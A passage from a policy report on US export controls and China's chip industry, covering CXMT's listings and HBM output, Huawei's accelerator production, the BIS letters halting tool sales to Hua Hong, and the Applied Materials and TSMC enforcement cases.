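#### Legal status

BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List along with the December 2024 rule, but not CXMT. Grunewald and Akula attribute CXMT's omission to heavy Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which gets 45 percent of its revenue from China. In May 2025, BIS was reportedly considering listing CXMT, but Grunewald and Akula think it shelved the idea for diplomatic reasons during the trade talks. In February 2026, they were still urging BIS to add the company.

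CXMT is on a different list, which the Pentagon keeps under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. Grunewald and Akula mistakenly write that BIS put it there. Mondaq's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List* explains that the law requires the Defense Secretary to name Chinese military companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. A listing restricts whom the Pentagon can buy from, but it doesn't stop anyone from selling a machine to CXMT.

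The Pentagon itself has been inconsistent about the company:

- In January 2025 it added CXMT to the list.
- On 13 February 2026 it published a new version and withdrew it the same day without giving a reason, The Washington Times (2026) reported. That version left CXMT out, according to Wccftech's *CXMT, YMTC Removed From Pentagon List, Opening Door for Chinese DRAM Adoption*.
- On 8 June 2026 it published a list of 188 companies that did include CXMT. TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) notes that a ban on Pentagon purchases from listed companies began on 30 June.

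AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026) reported that CXMT sued the Pentagon on 28 August. The company says it has no affiliation with the Chinese military and makes its chips for civilian use, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). In November, Senator Tom Cotton called for the government to ban CXMT from the American market entirely, according to Seyfferth's *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT* (2026). A ban would hurt CXMT's sales of ordinary memory more than its ability to make HBM.

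Adding CXMT to the Entity List would affect its supply of tools, but perhaps less than supporters of a listing hope. American toolmakers already need a licence if they know that a plant makes advanced memory, and a stack of HBM easily meets that definition. A listing would require a licence for all of CXMT's plants, whatever the seller knew. Tokyo Electron could still ship from Japan unless BIS withdrew Japan's exemption or Japan imposed its own restriction, and Japanese law gives the government much less power than American law does to single out a foreign company. CXMT also bought years' worth of tools in 2024, which would reduce the effect of a listing.

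#### Output in 2026

Grunewald and Akula estimate that Chinese manufacturers can produce about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H100. They assume eight stacks per accelerator and a packaging yield of 70 percent. The sum works only if they mean stacks:

7 million stacks ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 610,000 accelerators

If they really meant dies, and each stack contained eight, the same output would make 875,000 stacks and only about 77,000 accelerators.

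The figure of seven million stacks for 2026 looks far too high. A wafer holds roughly 580 HBM dies of about 110 square millimetres each, enough for 72 eight-die stacks at full yield. At CXMT's reported yield of 20 to 30 percent, a wafer produces 14 to 22 good stacks, so seven million stacks would take 320,000 to 480,000 wafers.

Using SemiAnalysis estimates, Epoch AI puts CXMT at 30,000 HBM wafer starts a month by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. A full year at the higher rate would be 360,000 wafers. Epoch calculates that the year's output is equivalent to only a quarter of that, about 90,000 wafers, because production grows gradually and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator. At 14 to 22 stacks per wafer, this gives 1.3 to 2 million stacks. Even at SK hynix's 70 percent yield, it would give only about 4.5 million.

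In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast about 2 million stacks for 2026, at the top of this range. Grunewald and Akula wrote before anyone had reported CXMT's yields, and they called their numbers highly uncertain. Their estimate is best read as what China might achieve in a later year.

The number of accelerators also depends on which model Huawei builds. Two million stacks are enough for 250,000 of the 910C, which uses eight stacks, or 500,000 of the 950DT, which uses four taller or newer ones. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC can supply Huawei with enough memory for about 240,000 working 950DTs in 2026, after allowing for the quarter of CXMT's HBM that goes to other Chinese chip designers.

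### Huawei's accelerators in 2026

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million accelerators for 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, comes from adding up the sources of memory:

| Accelerator | Units | Source of the memory | Bandwidth per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, possibly from CXMT | 1,600 GB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | What remains of the foreign stockpile | 3,200 GB/s |
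| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 4,000 GB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 4,000 GB/s |

(The second row combines the 280,000 units from the stockpile calculation with the 150,000 that smuggled memory had saved.)

Only 16 percent of these accelerators use Chinese HBM, and half use no HBM. The 950PR probably has memory similar to the kind in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Huawei sells the 950PR for processing prompts, which needs less bandwidth, and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating text. By the table's figures, the half of the accelerators that use HBM account for almost 70 percent of the total bandwidth.

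Nearly two fifths of Huawei's new computing power this year comes from 910Cs, which depend on the remaining stockpile of foreign memory. Each 950 does about half the arithmetic of an H100, so 1.07 million of them are equivalent to roughly 540,000 H100s. Epoch's total for Huawei is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which leaves about 340,000 for the 910Cs. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei can't go on making 910Cs unless it finds a replacement for the foreign memory.

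The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units, which is close to Epoch's total. This agreement is limited evidence that the total is right, because the largest number in the table, for the 950PR, also comes from a report of what Huawei plans to ship. Both figures may therefore be based on the company's own targets.

Other forecasts for the year are lower, mostly because they count fewer sources of memory or only one model:

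| Forecast | Accelerators in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 950DTs only |
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs with HBM from CXMT |
| Grunewald and Akula | 600,000 | Accelerators with Chinese HBM |
| Particle.news, citing Bloomberg | 600,000 | Huawei's plan for the 910C |
| Notebookcheck | About 1 million | 910Cs, given shortages of memory and dies |
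| Epoch AI, all sources | 1.5 million | All models and kinds of memory |

Excluding Grunewald and Akula's figure, the estimates of how many chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM are quite close, at 240,000 to 300,000, though some count the 950DT and others the 910C, which have different amounts of memory. The higher forecasts include foreign memory, and Epoch's total also includes the 950PR. Anyone who quotes a single number for Huawei's output should say which chips and memory sources it includes.

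### Memory or logic dies

Most of the evidence from late 2026 suggests that memory is the bottleneck for Huawei's accelerators with HBM. TrendForce names SMIC's capacity as the bottleneck for Chinese AI chips, as do Liang and Li.

CXMT's decision to go into production with a yield as low as 20 percent is good evidence of a shortage of advanced memory. According to Reuters, it did so because Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough of this memory to raise their output. Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers had raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent the month before, as memory costs complicated their plans to expand. Huawei has also built half of this year's accelerators around memory that it probably would not have chosen if HBM were plentiful. Patel and colleagues note that in the 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography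 machines or access to TSMC.

A rough wafer count supports the same conclusion. Epoch's 1.5 million accelerators need 3 million working logic dies, or 3.75 million if a fifth of the packages fail. At the die sizes and yields reported for SMIC, making them would take about 5,500 to 9,700 wafers a month. Even the lowest estimate of China's advanced output, just under 20,000 wafers a month, is about twice the upper figure. Phone chips and other designers also need wafers, but Huawei has priority for much of SMIC's capacity. Some of the dies for the 910C may also come from TSMC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that the 2.9 million dies Huawei obtained there were enough for 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C, though Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use them up by the middle of 2026.

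Epoch AI agrees that HBM is the limit, but its model can't show this, because Epoch assumes that Huawei will have enough logic dies and packaging capacity through 2028 for all the HBM it gets. If either runs short, Epoch's figures for Chinese HBM become upper bounds. The argument also doesn't apply to the 950PR, which needs no HBM. Its output probably depends on SMIC's wafers or on customer demand. Huawei would also have had less reason to shrink the 950's dies if logic dies were abundant.

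The memory shortage greatly reduces Huawei's output, but the size of the effect is hard to measure. Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every logic die, but at most 300,000 without foreign memory. At a yield of 40 percent, 5 million accelerators would take about 26,000 good-quality wafers a month before packaging losses. SMIC could produce that many on Patel and colleagues' own high estimate of its capacity, but on the lower estimate all of China produces fewer.

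Huawei's memory shortage should ease as CXMT expands. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from about 3 times to 9 times, so Huawei's weaker processors will account for more of the gap. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would still produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

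Smuggling would do little to change this. Epoch also considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, and its output reaches about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, and around $300 billion or more at the price the Shenzhen broker quoted in November.

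## The 2026 letters halting tool sales to Hua Hong

The HBM rule gave Chinese buyers months to prepare, but in April 2026 BIS acted through private letters. It ordered several American toolmakers to halt certain shipments to two factories run by Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. BIS did not have to show that Hua Hong or any of its suppliers had broken a rule.

### The order

Freifeld reported the letters for Reuters on 28 April, the week after they went out. Two people familiar with the matter told her that at least a few companies had received letters, and that they believed Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were among them. The Commerce Department declined to comment, and nobody has published the text.

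The letters covered tools and other materials for two sites:

- Fab 6 in Shanghai belongs to Huali, the group's contract chipmaking business. Huali's website describes it as a plant for 28 and 22 nm chips.
- The other site, 8a, does not appear on the website. Freifeld's sources think it is still under construction.

US officials believed these sites might make China's most advanced chips. Reuters had reported in March that Huali was preparing a 7 nm process at Fab 6, where development began in 2025 with support from SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker. Huawei was also planning to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. SMIC was then the only Chinese company that could make 7 nm chips, so a second producer would have eased one of the constraints on Huawei's chip supply.

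Hua Hong was not on the Entity List. FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, notes that neither the group nor Huali was under any trade sanctions. In November 2025, the Pentagon reportedly considered adding Hua Hong to its own list of Chinese military companies.

Since 2022, the rules have required a licence for tools going to a Chinese plant that the seller knows makes advanced chips. They also require one for tools on the control list if the seller doesn't know what kind of chips the plant makes. A seller with good grounds to think that a plant makes only 28 nm chips doesn't need a licence, and Huali's website provided such grounds. That belief became harder to defend after the Reuters story in March, though the story relied on unnamed sources and was not proof. Once the letters arrived,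 the companies that received them needed a licence whatever they had believed about the plant.

A letter like this formally imposes a licence requirement, though FDD calls it a ban. The difference is often small, because applications for advanced Chinese plants face a presumption of denial and some go unanswered for a long time. In August 2025 Applied Materials expected its Chinese sales to drop, partly because so many of its applications were still pending, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Firm Projects Continued BIS Export Licensing Delays* (2025). A pending application stops a shipment as a refusal would, but gives the company no decision to dispute.

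Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, welcomed the letters but told Freifeld that they would have no effect unless they covered all shipments by American toolmakers, including those from subsidiaries abroad. A foreign subsidiary is not legally an American company for these purposes, and the tools it makes abroad do not automatically come under US rules. KLA, for example, has factories in Germany, Israel and Singapore. Without the text of the letters, it is impossible to tell how BIS dealt with these shipments.

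### What followed

On the day of the report, shares in Lam Research fell 3.1 percent, KLA 4.7 percent and Applied Materials 5.8 percent. One of Freifeld's sources said that suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if the tools were for a new plant or one switching to more advanced chips. KLA earned $830 million from all its Chinese customers in the first quarter of 2026, so losses in the billions would have to be spread over several suppliers or several years.

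The companies' later figures don't show a loss on that scale, although none of the companies reports sales to Hua Hong separately. Lam Research (2026) got 34 percent of its revenue from China in the quarter before most of the halt's effect could appear, and 26 percent in the next quarter. It gave no reason for the fall, which could also come from strong sales elsewhere. In May, Applied Materials (2026) still expected its Chinese revenue for the year to be flat or slightly higher, according to a summary of its earnings call.

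Revenue at Hua Hong's stock-market-listed company, Hua Hong Grace, is almost no evidence of how the letters affected the factories BIS was worried about. Hua Hong Grace's *二零二六年第二季度业绩公布* (2026) reports record revenue of $717.5 million in the quarter of the letters, up 27 percent on the year before. The company later bought 97.5 percent of Huali Microelectronics, according to Chen's *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* (2026), but the purchase seems to have left out Fab 6. Hua Hong Grace's *华虹宏力半导体有限公司二零二六年第三季度业绩公布* (2026) describes only one Shanghai plant for 300 mm wafers, in the Jinqiao and Zhangjiang areas, while Fab 6 is in Kangqiao.

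It is also unclear whether the letters slowed Huali's 7 nm work. BIS acted before any proven violation, but the project was about a year old when the letters arrived, so Huali may already have bought many of the tools it needed. Freifeld also notes that Huali might replace American tools with foreign or Chinese ones.

### Four powers that need no past violation

The letters to the toolmakers are called is-informed letters, after the clause in the regulations that lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence. BIS has other powers that do not require a past violation either. It can put a company on the Entity List, issue a temporary denial order against it, or put it on the Unverified List, which names foreign parties that BIS has been unable to check.

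| | Is-informed letter | Entity List | Temporary denial order | Unverified List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section of the export regulations | 744.23(b) for advanced chips, with similar clauses for weapons and military uses | 744.11 and 744.16 | 766.24 | 744.15 |
| Evidence needed | An unacceptable risk that the goods will go to a restricted use | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to see a significant risk to US security or foreign policy | A violation that is about to happen or is likely | A check on the party that BIS could not complete |
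| Who decides | A senior BIS official | A committee of four or five departments, by majority vote | The head of enforcement at BIS | BIS |
| Speed | A day, if necessary | Usually weeks | Days | Usually months |
| Publicity | None required | Published | Published | Published |
| Effect | The recipient needs a licence for the exports named | Everyone needs a licence for specified exports to the party | The party may not take part in trade in goods under US rules | Licence exceptions end, and the buyer must sign a statement |
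| Duration | Until BIS withdraws it | Until the committee votes unanimously to remove the party | Up to 180 days, renewable | Until BIS can verify the party |
| How to challenge it | Apply for a licence, or appeal within BIS | Ask the same committee for removal | Appeal to an administrative law judge, then to the head of BIS | Help BIS to complete the check |

#### Letters

The legal test for a letter is easy to meet. BIS has to find an "unacceptable risk" that goods will be put to a use that the regulations restrict, such as making advanced chips in China. It doesn't have to show its evidence to the company or put the case to other departments. An official can give the notice by telephone, as long as a written version follows within two working days.

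BIS cannot write a letter for any reason it likes, however. The risk has to concern one of the uses in the regulations, and the goods have to be under American jurisdiction. A letter also binds only the person who gets it. (The same clause lets BIS give its notice to everyone at once, by amending the regulations.)

BIS has sent such letters to chip and toolmaking companies before. In 2022 it wrote to Nvidia and AMD about their best AI chips, and to Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA about tools for advanced Chinese plants. Those restrictions later became rules for the whole industry. Freifeld writes that BIS has used letters fairly often under the Trump administration, but that the restrictions have not always become regulations.

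#### The Entity List

Adding a company to the Entity List requires more evidence, but the test is still based on risk. The committee must have reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the company "poses a significant risk of being or becoming involved" in activities against US interests. A police officer needs roughly the same level of evidence to stop someone in the street. A secret report can be enough for a listing, and the public notice usually gives only a sentence or two of explanation.

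The committee has 30 days to vote after a department makes a proposal. A department that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials. BIS then publishes the listing, and goods already on their way to the buyer are normally allowed through. A well-informed buyer can therefore receive a good deal of equipment while the departments decide.

#### Temporary denial orders

A temporary denial order is much harsher than a letter because it cuts a party off from all trade in goods covered by US rules and warns everyone else not to supply it. BIS can get one without first hearing the other side. The order has to prevent an "imminent" violation, meaning one that is either about to happen or very likely, even if BIS doesn't know the date.

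BIS often shows that a violation is likely by pointing to an earlier one. In April 2022, for example, it issued orders against Aeroflot and other Russian airlines, which had already flown US-controlled aircraft to Russia without licences. Such orders are poorly suited to stopping sales that are dangerous but legal, because there is no violation to prevent.

#### The Unverified List

BIS sends officials to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. If BIS can't complete a check for reasons outside its control, it may put the buyer on the Unverified List. In China, the Ministry of Commerce has to agree to each visit, so when a check can't be completed, the cause is often the government rather than the company.

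Being on the Unverified List does little by itself. A listed company can still buy goods that need no licence, once it has signed a statement about how it will use them and agreed to cooperate with checks. But under a policy dating from October 2022, if the host government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it starts the process for the stricter Entity List. BIS put YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, on the Unverified List that October and on the Entity List in December.

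KLA writes in its quarterly report that US Customs has also recently held up some of its products bound for China because of questions about the customer or what the products could do. Customs can hold shipments at American ports whether or not BIS has sent a letter, but these holds don't affect tools made abroad.

#### Challenges in court

Companies are unlikely to get a court to reverse any of these decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from ordinary judicial review, in which a judge asks whether an agency acted reasonably. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but both are hard to prove. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, made the second argument against its Entity List entry, and in 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the entry.

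This matters for the debate about giving BIS more freedom to act early. The agency's legal standards already allow it to act on a risk, and courts rarely interfere. It is limited more by what it knows and which sellers it can reach.

### A hypothetical HBM factory

Suppose Plant X, an imaginary Chinese factory that makes ordinary DRAM, has ordered etching machines that remove 6 micrometres of silicon a minute, just under the countrywide limit of 7. US intelligence learns that its managers plan to use the machines for the vertical wires in HBM stacks. Plant X is not on any list, it has told its suppliers that it makes only ordinary memory, and the machines will ship in three weeks.

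A plant that makes HBM counts as an advanced plant under the 2022 rules, so a seller who knew of the plan would need a licence. This seller doesn't know, and has good reason to believe what the customer told it. Unless BIS intervenes, the sale can go ahead and the seller will have done nothing wrong.

| Power | American seller, shipping from the United States | Dutch or Japanese seller, shipping from home |
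|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Stops the shipment at once | Probably stops nothing |
| Entity List | Stops this and later shipments by all American sellers, if the committee acts within three weeks | Probably stops nothing |
| Temporary denial order | Stops the shipment only if BIS can show a likely violation | Probably stops nothing |
| Unverified List | Unlikely to be ready in time, and would only require a signed statement | No effect |

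If the seller is American, the letter is the obvious choice. BIS could send it the day after the intelligence arrived, and it could cover spare parts and software as well as the machines. But Plant X could then order from another American company that had not received a letter, so BIS would have to write to every firm that makes a suitable etcher.

An Entity List entry would close that gap because it applies to all sellers. If the committee took its full 30 days, though, the entry might come too late for this order. BIS could send the letter first and then propose the listing, which would also cover the next order.

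The case for a temporary denial order depends on whether Plant X lied about its plans. If it only changed them, no violation is expected. If it signed a false statement about them to get the machines, that could itself be a violation, and BIS could argue that more were likely. Intelligence reports don't always show which happened. BIS would also have to decide how much of the report to use in the order, which it has to publish.

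BIS could ask to inspect Plant X, but an inspector would find a factory making ordinary DRAM, because the new machines haven't arrived. The company would pass the check and stay off the Unverified List. Even if China blocked the visit, the first 60-day period would end more than a month after the machines were delivered.

None of this does much to restrict sellers in the Netherlands or Japan. BIS can send a letter to a foreign company, but the letter is binding only for goods subject to US export rules. A foreign-made product going to China usually falls under those rules if more than 25 percent of its value is controlled American content, and many foreign tools contain less. The foreign direct product rule could cover some of those tools, but its December 2024 versions for chipmaking equipment exempt exporters in both countries, even when the buyer is on the Entity List.

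The remaining option is to ask the Dutch or Japanese government to act. Like the United States, both can tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence, but on narrower grounds. The EU rule mainly covers weapons of mass destruction and military uses in countries under an arms embargo. HBM for a commercial AI chip does not clearly fit either category, although a government that wanted to help could take China's military-civil fusion into account or add the item to its national control list.

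BIS could also withdraw the exemptions. FDD wants Washington to raise the possibility of applying the foreign direct product rule to allies' tools, to press them to tighten their own controls. Threatening to apply the rule might work better than applying it, since The Hague and Tokyo would see its use as overriding their own decisions. Either way, three weeks is very little time to persuade an ally.

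The example also assumes that the intelligence reaches the right official at BIS in time, which proposals to add intelligence staff there are meant to ensure.

### The toolmakers' objection

A company that gets a letter loses the order, and a competitor without one can take it. American toolmakers say US export rules in general put them at a similar disadvantage. Applied Materials (2026) tells investors that the rules have had a "disparate impact on companies in different jurisdictions" and have exposed it to more foreign and Chinese competition. According to S and Chakravarty's report for Reuters, its chief executive, Gary Dickerson, complained in late 2025 that foreign rivals were still selling to Chinese companies his firm could not serve. The House Select Committee's sales figures support his claim, as ASML and Tokyo Electron sold far more to restricted Chinese companies in 2024 than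 the three American firms did.

But most of this is an objection to controls that cover only American exporters, and replacing the letters with a public rule would not fix that. Even if BIS had published a rule about Fab 6 that applied to every American exporter, Tokyo Electron could still have shipped an etcher from Japan.

The objection specific to letters is that BIS may stop one American company's sales and overlook a competitor that sells similar machines under the same law. The harm in the Hua Hong case was probably small, because the three largest American suppliers all seem to have received letters, but outsiders can't check this. A week after the letters went out, FDD could not tell whether other American manufacturers had received one or whether more Hua Hong sites were covered. A company that suspects unequal treatment has no public text to compare with its own letter.

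Because the letters are secret, investors also have to learn about them from the press. KLA's quarterly report, filed around the time of the Reuters story, describes Commerce Department rules going back to 2022 that affect its sales to China, but does not mention a letter.

Defenders of letters can reply that a public rule gives buyers time to stock up, as they did with HBM before the December 2024 rule. If BIS had announced in March that it was considering a rule for Fab 6, Huali would have had a strong reason to bring its orders forward.

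A public rule does not have to come with a warning, which weakens the reply. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to AI chips in November 2026, the rule took effect the day it was published, and the 60-day comment period came afterwards. Most of the stockpiling before the HBM rule happened because word got out while officials were still working on it, and because BIS then allowed a delay. Still, a rule usually involves more departments than a letter, and often more governments, so it is harder to keep secret during drafting.

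A letter doesn't stay secret for long. Reuters reported the Hua Hong letters within about a week, and Huali would have noticed once its deliveries stopped. It could then rush orders to any supplier still free to sell. Most of the advantage of surprise was gone by the end of April, but the unequal treatment of sellers lasts as long as the letters do.

BIS handled this fairly well in 2022. It wrote to Nvidia in late August and published a rule for all exporters on 7 October, so Nvidia was at a disadvantage for about six weeks. The Hua Hong letters are now more than seven months old, and there is no public sign that BIS has turned them into a rule or put Hua Hong on the Entity List. The risk of stockpiling justifies the first few weeks of that delay, but hardly the rest. The delay may have a diplomatic reason. The letters went out shortly before President Trump was due to meet President Xi in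 Beijing, and a private letter is easier to withdraw than a published rule, as BIS had found with its letters on chip-design software in 2025.

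## Two violations found after delivery

In September 2020 BIS sent Applied Materials the same kind of letter about SMIC, and the company then shipped SMIC 54 machines through South Korea. TSMC made more than two million AI dies that ended up with Huawei. In both cases the goods had arrived before BIS intervened.

### Ion implanters by way of South Korea

An ion implanter bombards a wafer with ions to make transistors. Until September 2020, Applied built the main modules of its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them straight to SMIC. That spring its trade-compliance staff had begun to prepare for possible restrictions on Chinese military users. They worked out a second route, which BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) reconstructs from internal documents:

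1. SMIC orders an implanter, and the Gloucester plant builds part of each module.
2. The plant sends the modules, with almost all the missing parts, to Applied's subsidiary in South Korea.
3. Workers there finish and test them. (Some modules needed no work and simply waited in storage.)
4. The subsidiary ships the equipment to SMIC in China.

Only SMIC's implanters went this way. Applied kept supplying every other customer from Gloucester.

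Applied made its last direct shipment without a licence on 21 September 2020, four days before the letter. The day after the letter, a manager told staff to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea. Applied also asked BIS for licences to ship directly, but was afraid to wait for them. Foreign competitors were trying to win SMIC's business, and losing all of it would have cost Applied more than $1 billion a year.

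The first implanter left South Korea on 23 March 2021, three months after BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, and the last on 3 June 2022. The 54 shipments were worth $118.45 million. Twenty-nine went to one SMIC subsidiary in Beijing, whose expansion was waiting for implanters, according to SMIC's leaders. BIS also charged Applied with two attempted shipments, in November 2020 and July 2022, bringing the total to 56 violations and $126.25 million.

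#### The company's legal theory

Applied's compliance staff believed that the work in South Korea made the implanters foreign, and that the 25 percent test for controlled American content would therefore decide whether US rules applied. They relied on "substantial transformation", a customs test of a product's country of origin, and gave most weight to hours of labour. The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block for machines that passed their checklist.

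BIS replied that this test appears nowhere in the export regulations. Applied had begun each implanter in Massachusetts to fill an order from SMIC, and had sent nearly all the parts from there, so the equipment was still American. Labour hours were irrelevant, and the 25 percent limit did not apply because there was no foreign machine with American content to measure.

Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026) treats the case as active evasion. But BIS repeatedly calls the theory a misunderstanding in its order, and it did not charge Applied with knowingly breaking the rules. Freifeld and Ward reported for Reuters that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations. The emails fit either reading, since a company can design a route to get around a restriction and still believe it is legal.

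ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty* points out that the settlement also leaves exporters unsure how to treat goods they assemble abroad from American parts. BIS's reasoning depended on almost everything coming from Gloucester. If Applied had started building the machines in South Korea and bought most of the parts there, the shipments might have been legal at the time. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty* notes that BIS has since added a foreign direct product rule that covers some foreign-made tools for SMIC.

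#### The penalty and the delay

Applied settled on 11 February 2026 for $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. It was the second-highest penalty BIS had ever imposed, though it equalled about 1 percent of Applied's 2022 revenue. Applied also accepted two audits and a three-year export ban, which BIS suspended.

Almost four years and eleven months had passed since the first shipment. The table compares the case with two others in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). (Cadence is an American maker of chip-design tools.)

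| Company | Goods and buyer | Value | BIS penalty | From last violation to penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Ion implanters for SMIC | $126 million | $252 million | 3 years 7 months |
| Cadence | Chip-design tools for a Chinese military university | $45 million | $95 million | 4 years 10 months |
| Bosch | Sensors and car software for Huawei | $72 million | $36 million | 1 year 9 months |

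Bosch reported its own violations and paid half the value of the goods. The German engineering firm Exyte also reported itself, and paid $1.5 million for violations involving $2.85 million of equipment for SMIC's Beijing plant (Edwards 2026, *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*). Relative to the value of the goods, both paid about a quarter of what Applied did. The lower penalties give companies a strong reason to report violations they know about, but don't help when a company thinks it is obeying the law.

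#### What BIS could have known

BIS already had the power to stop the Korean shipments. Its letter covered re-exports from other countries, and from December 2020 SMIC's listing covered all American goods. The senior managers of Applied and SMIC knew about the Korean route, but nothing in the order suggests that BIS knew about it when the shipments began.

Some of this information was available to BIS. Applied had filed more than 100 licence applications for SMIC, so BIS knew how much Applied wanted to keep SMIC as a customer. American export declarations should also have shown half-built implanters going to a Korean site that had mainly refurbished old ones. Applied could have asked BIS for an advisory opinion before the first shipment.

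The BIS case number ends in 21, which may mean the agency opened its file in 2021. If so, machines were probably still leaving South Korea while investigators worked, and the delay was partly a failure to act. Applied had made only 20 of the 54 shipments by 23 September 2021, so BIS could have stopped the other 34 even if it had discovered the violations six months late.

BIS was also slow to answer the licence applications, some of which had been pending since late 2020. A quick refusal might have made Applied's managers more careful, but it would not have settled the legal question, because those applications were for direct shipments from Massachusetts.

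### TSMC's dies in Huawei's accelerators

After the 2020 controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, outsiders assumed that SMIC made the logic die in the Ascend 910B, Huawei's main accelerator before the 910C. Articles such as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* published photographs of the die under that assumption. In 2024, TechInsights took a 910B apart and found that TSMC had made the die.

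The die matched a chip that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo was not on a US restricted list, Clarke notes in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, and Reuters could not establish how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei.

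Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* considered a more innocent explanation, that Huawei was using up dies it had bought before 2020, but doubted that it had enough for the half a million processors it was selling that year. The photographs also count against that explanation, because the 910B's die has fewer cores than the one TSMC used to make for Huawei.

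American officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies for orders placed through shell companies, and that Huawei now had all of them, according to the study quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis based its figure of 2.9 million on about $500 million of wafers that Huawei bought through Sophgo, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Huawei allegedly smuggled 2.9 million TSMC dies*. The two estimates are compatible because the officials gave only a minimum.

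At a 40 percent yield, or the 32 good dies per wafer calculated earlier, SMIC would have needed 62,500 to 90,000 wafers to make as many dies. That is three to four and a half months of China's entire advanced chip production, by the lowest estimate. Huawei was still benefiting from the TSMC dies a year after the discovery. In October 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found them in several samples of the newer 910C.

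#### What TSMC and BIS could have known

TSMC knew that a Chinese customer was ordering many large 7 nm dies, which few products other than data-centre processors need. The chip's design may have been another clue, since Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* says it closely resembled the Ascend 910 that TSMC had once made for Huawei. But the die photographs show significant differences as well as similarities, so it is hard to say whether TSMC's engineers should have recognised the design.

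In October 2023, BIS had told chipmakers to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. Sophgo's order probably didn't match that description. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also made on a 7 nm process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, a die of 665 square millimetres would have about 44 billion. Bare logic dies also come without memory.

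BIS had the authority it needed here too. TSMC needed a licence to make chips for Huawei, and since October 2022 it had needed one to send any Chinese customer an AI chip above the performance limits. BIS could also have sent TSMC a letter about Sophgo if it had suspected the order. But BIS and TSMC both lacked reliable information about the chip and its real buyer.

BIS could have done more to get that information. For more than a year, its system relied heavily on what customers told chipmakers about their own designs. The government could also have bought a 910B and had it taken apart, as TechInsights did. An earlier teardown would still have come too late for the first batch, but it might have stopped some of the later ones.

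### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded to the problem within about three months. In January 2025 it added 16 companies to the Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore. The same month it issued BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule. (A foundry is a contract chipmaker.)

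BIS conceded in the rule that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed its performance limits. It also explained why foundries miss such chips. A customer can lie about a chip's performance, or have another firm package several harmless-looking dies into a powerful product. Contracts can bar a foundry from studying the design file, and a chip's speed is hard to judge from that file anyway.

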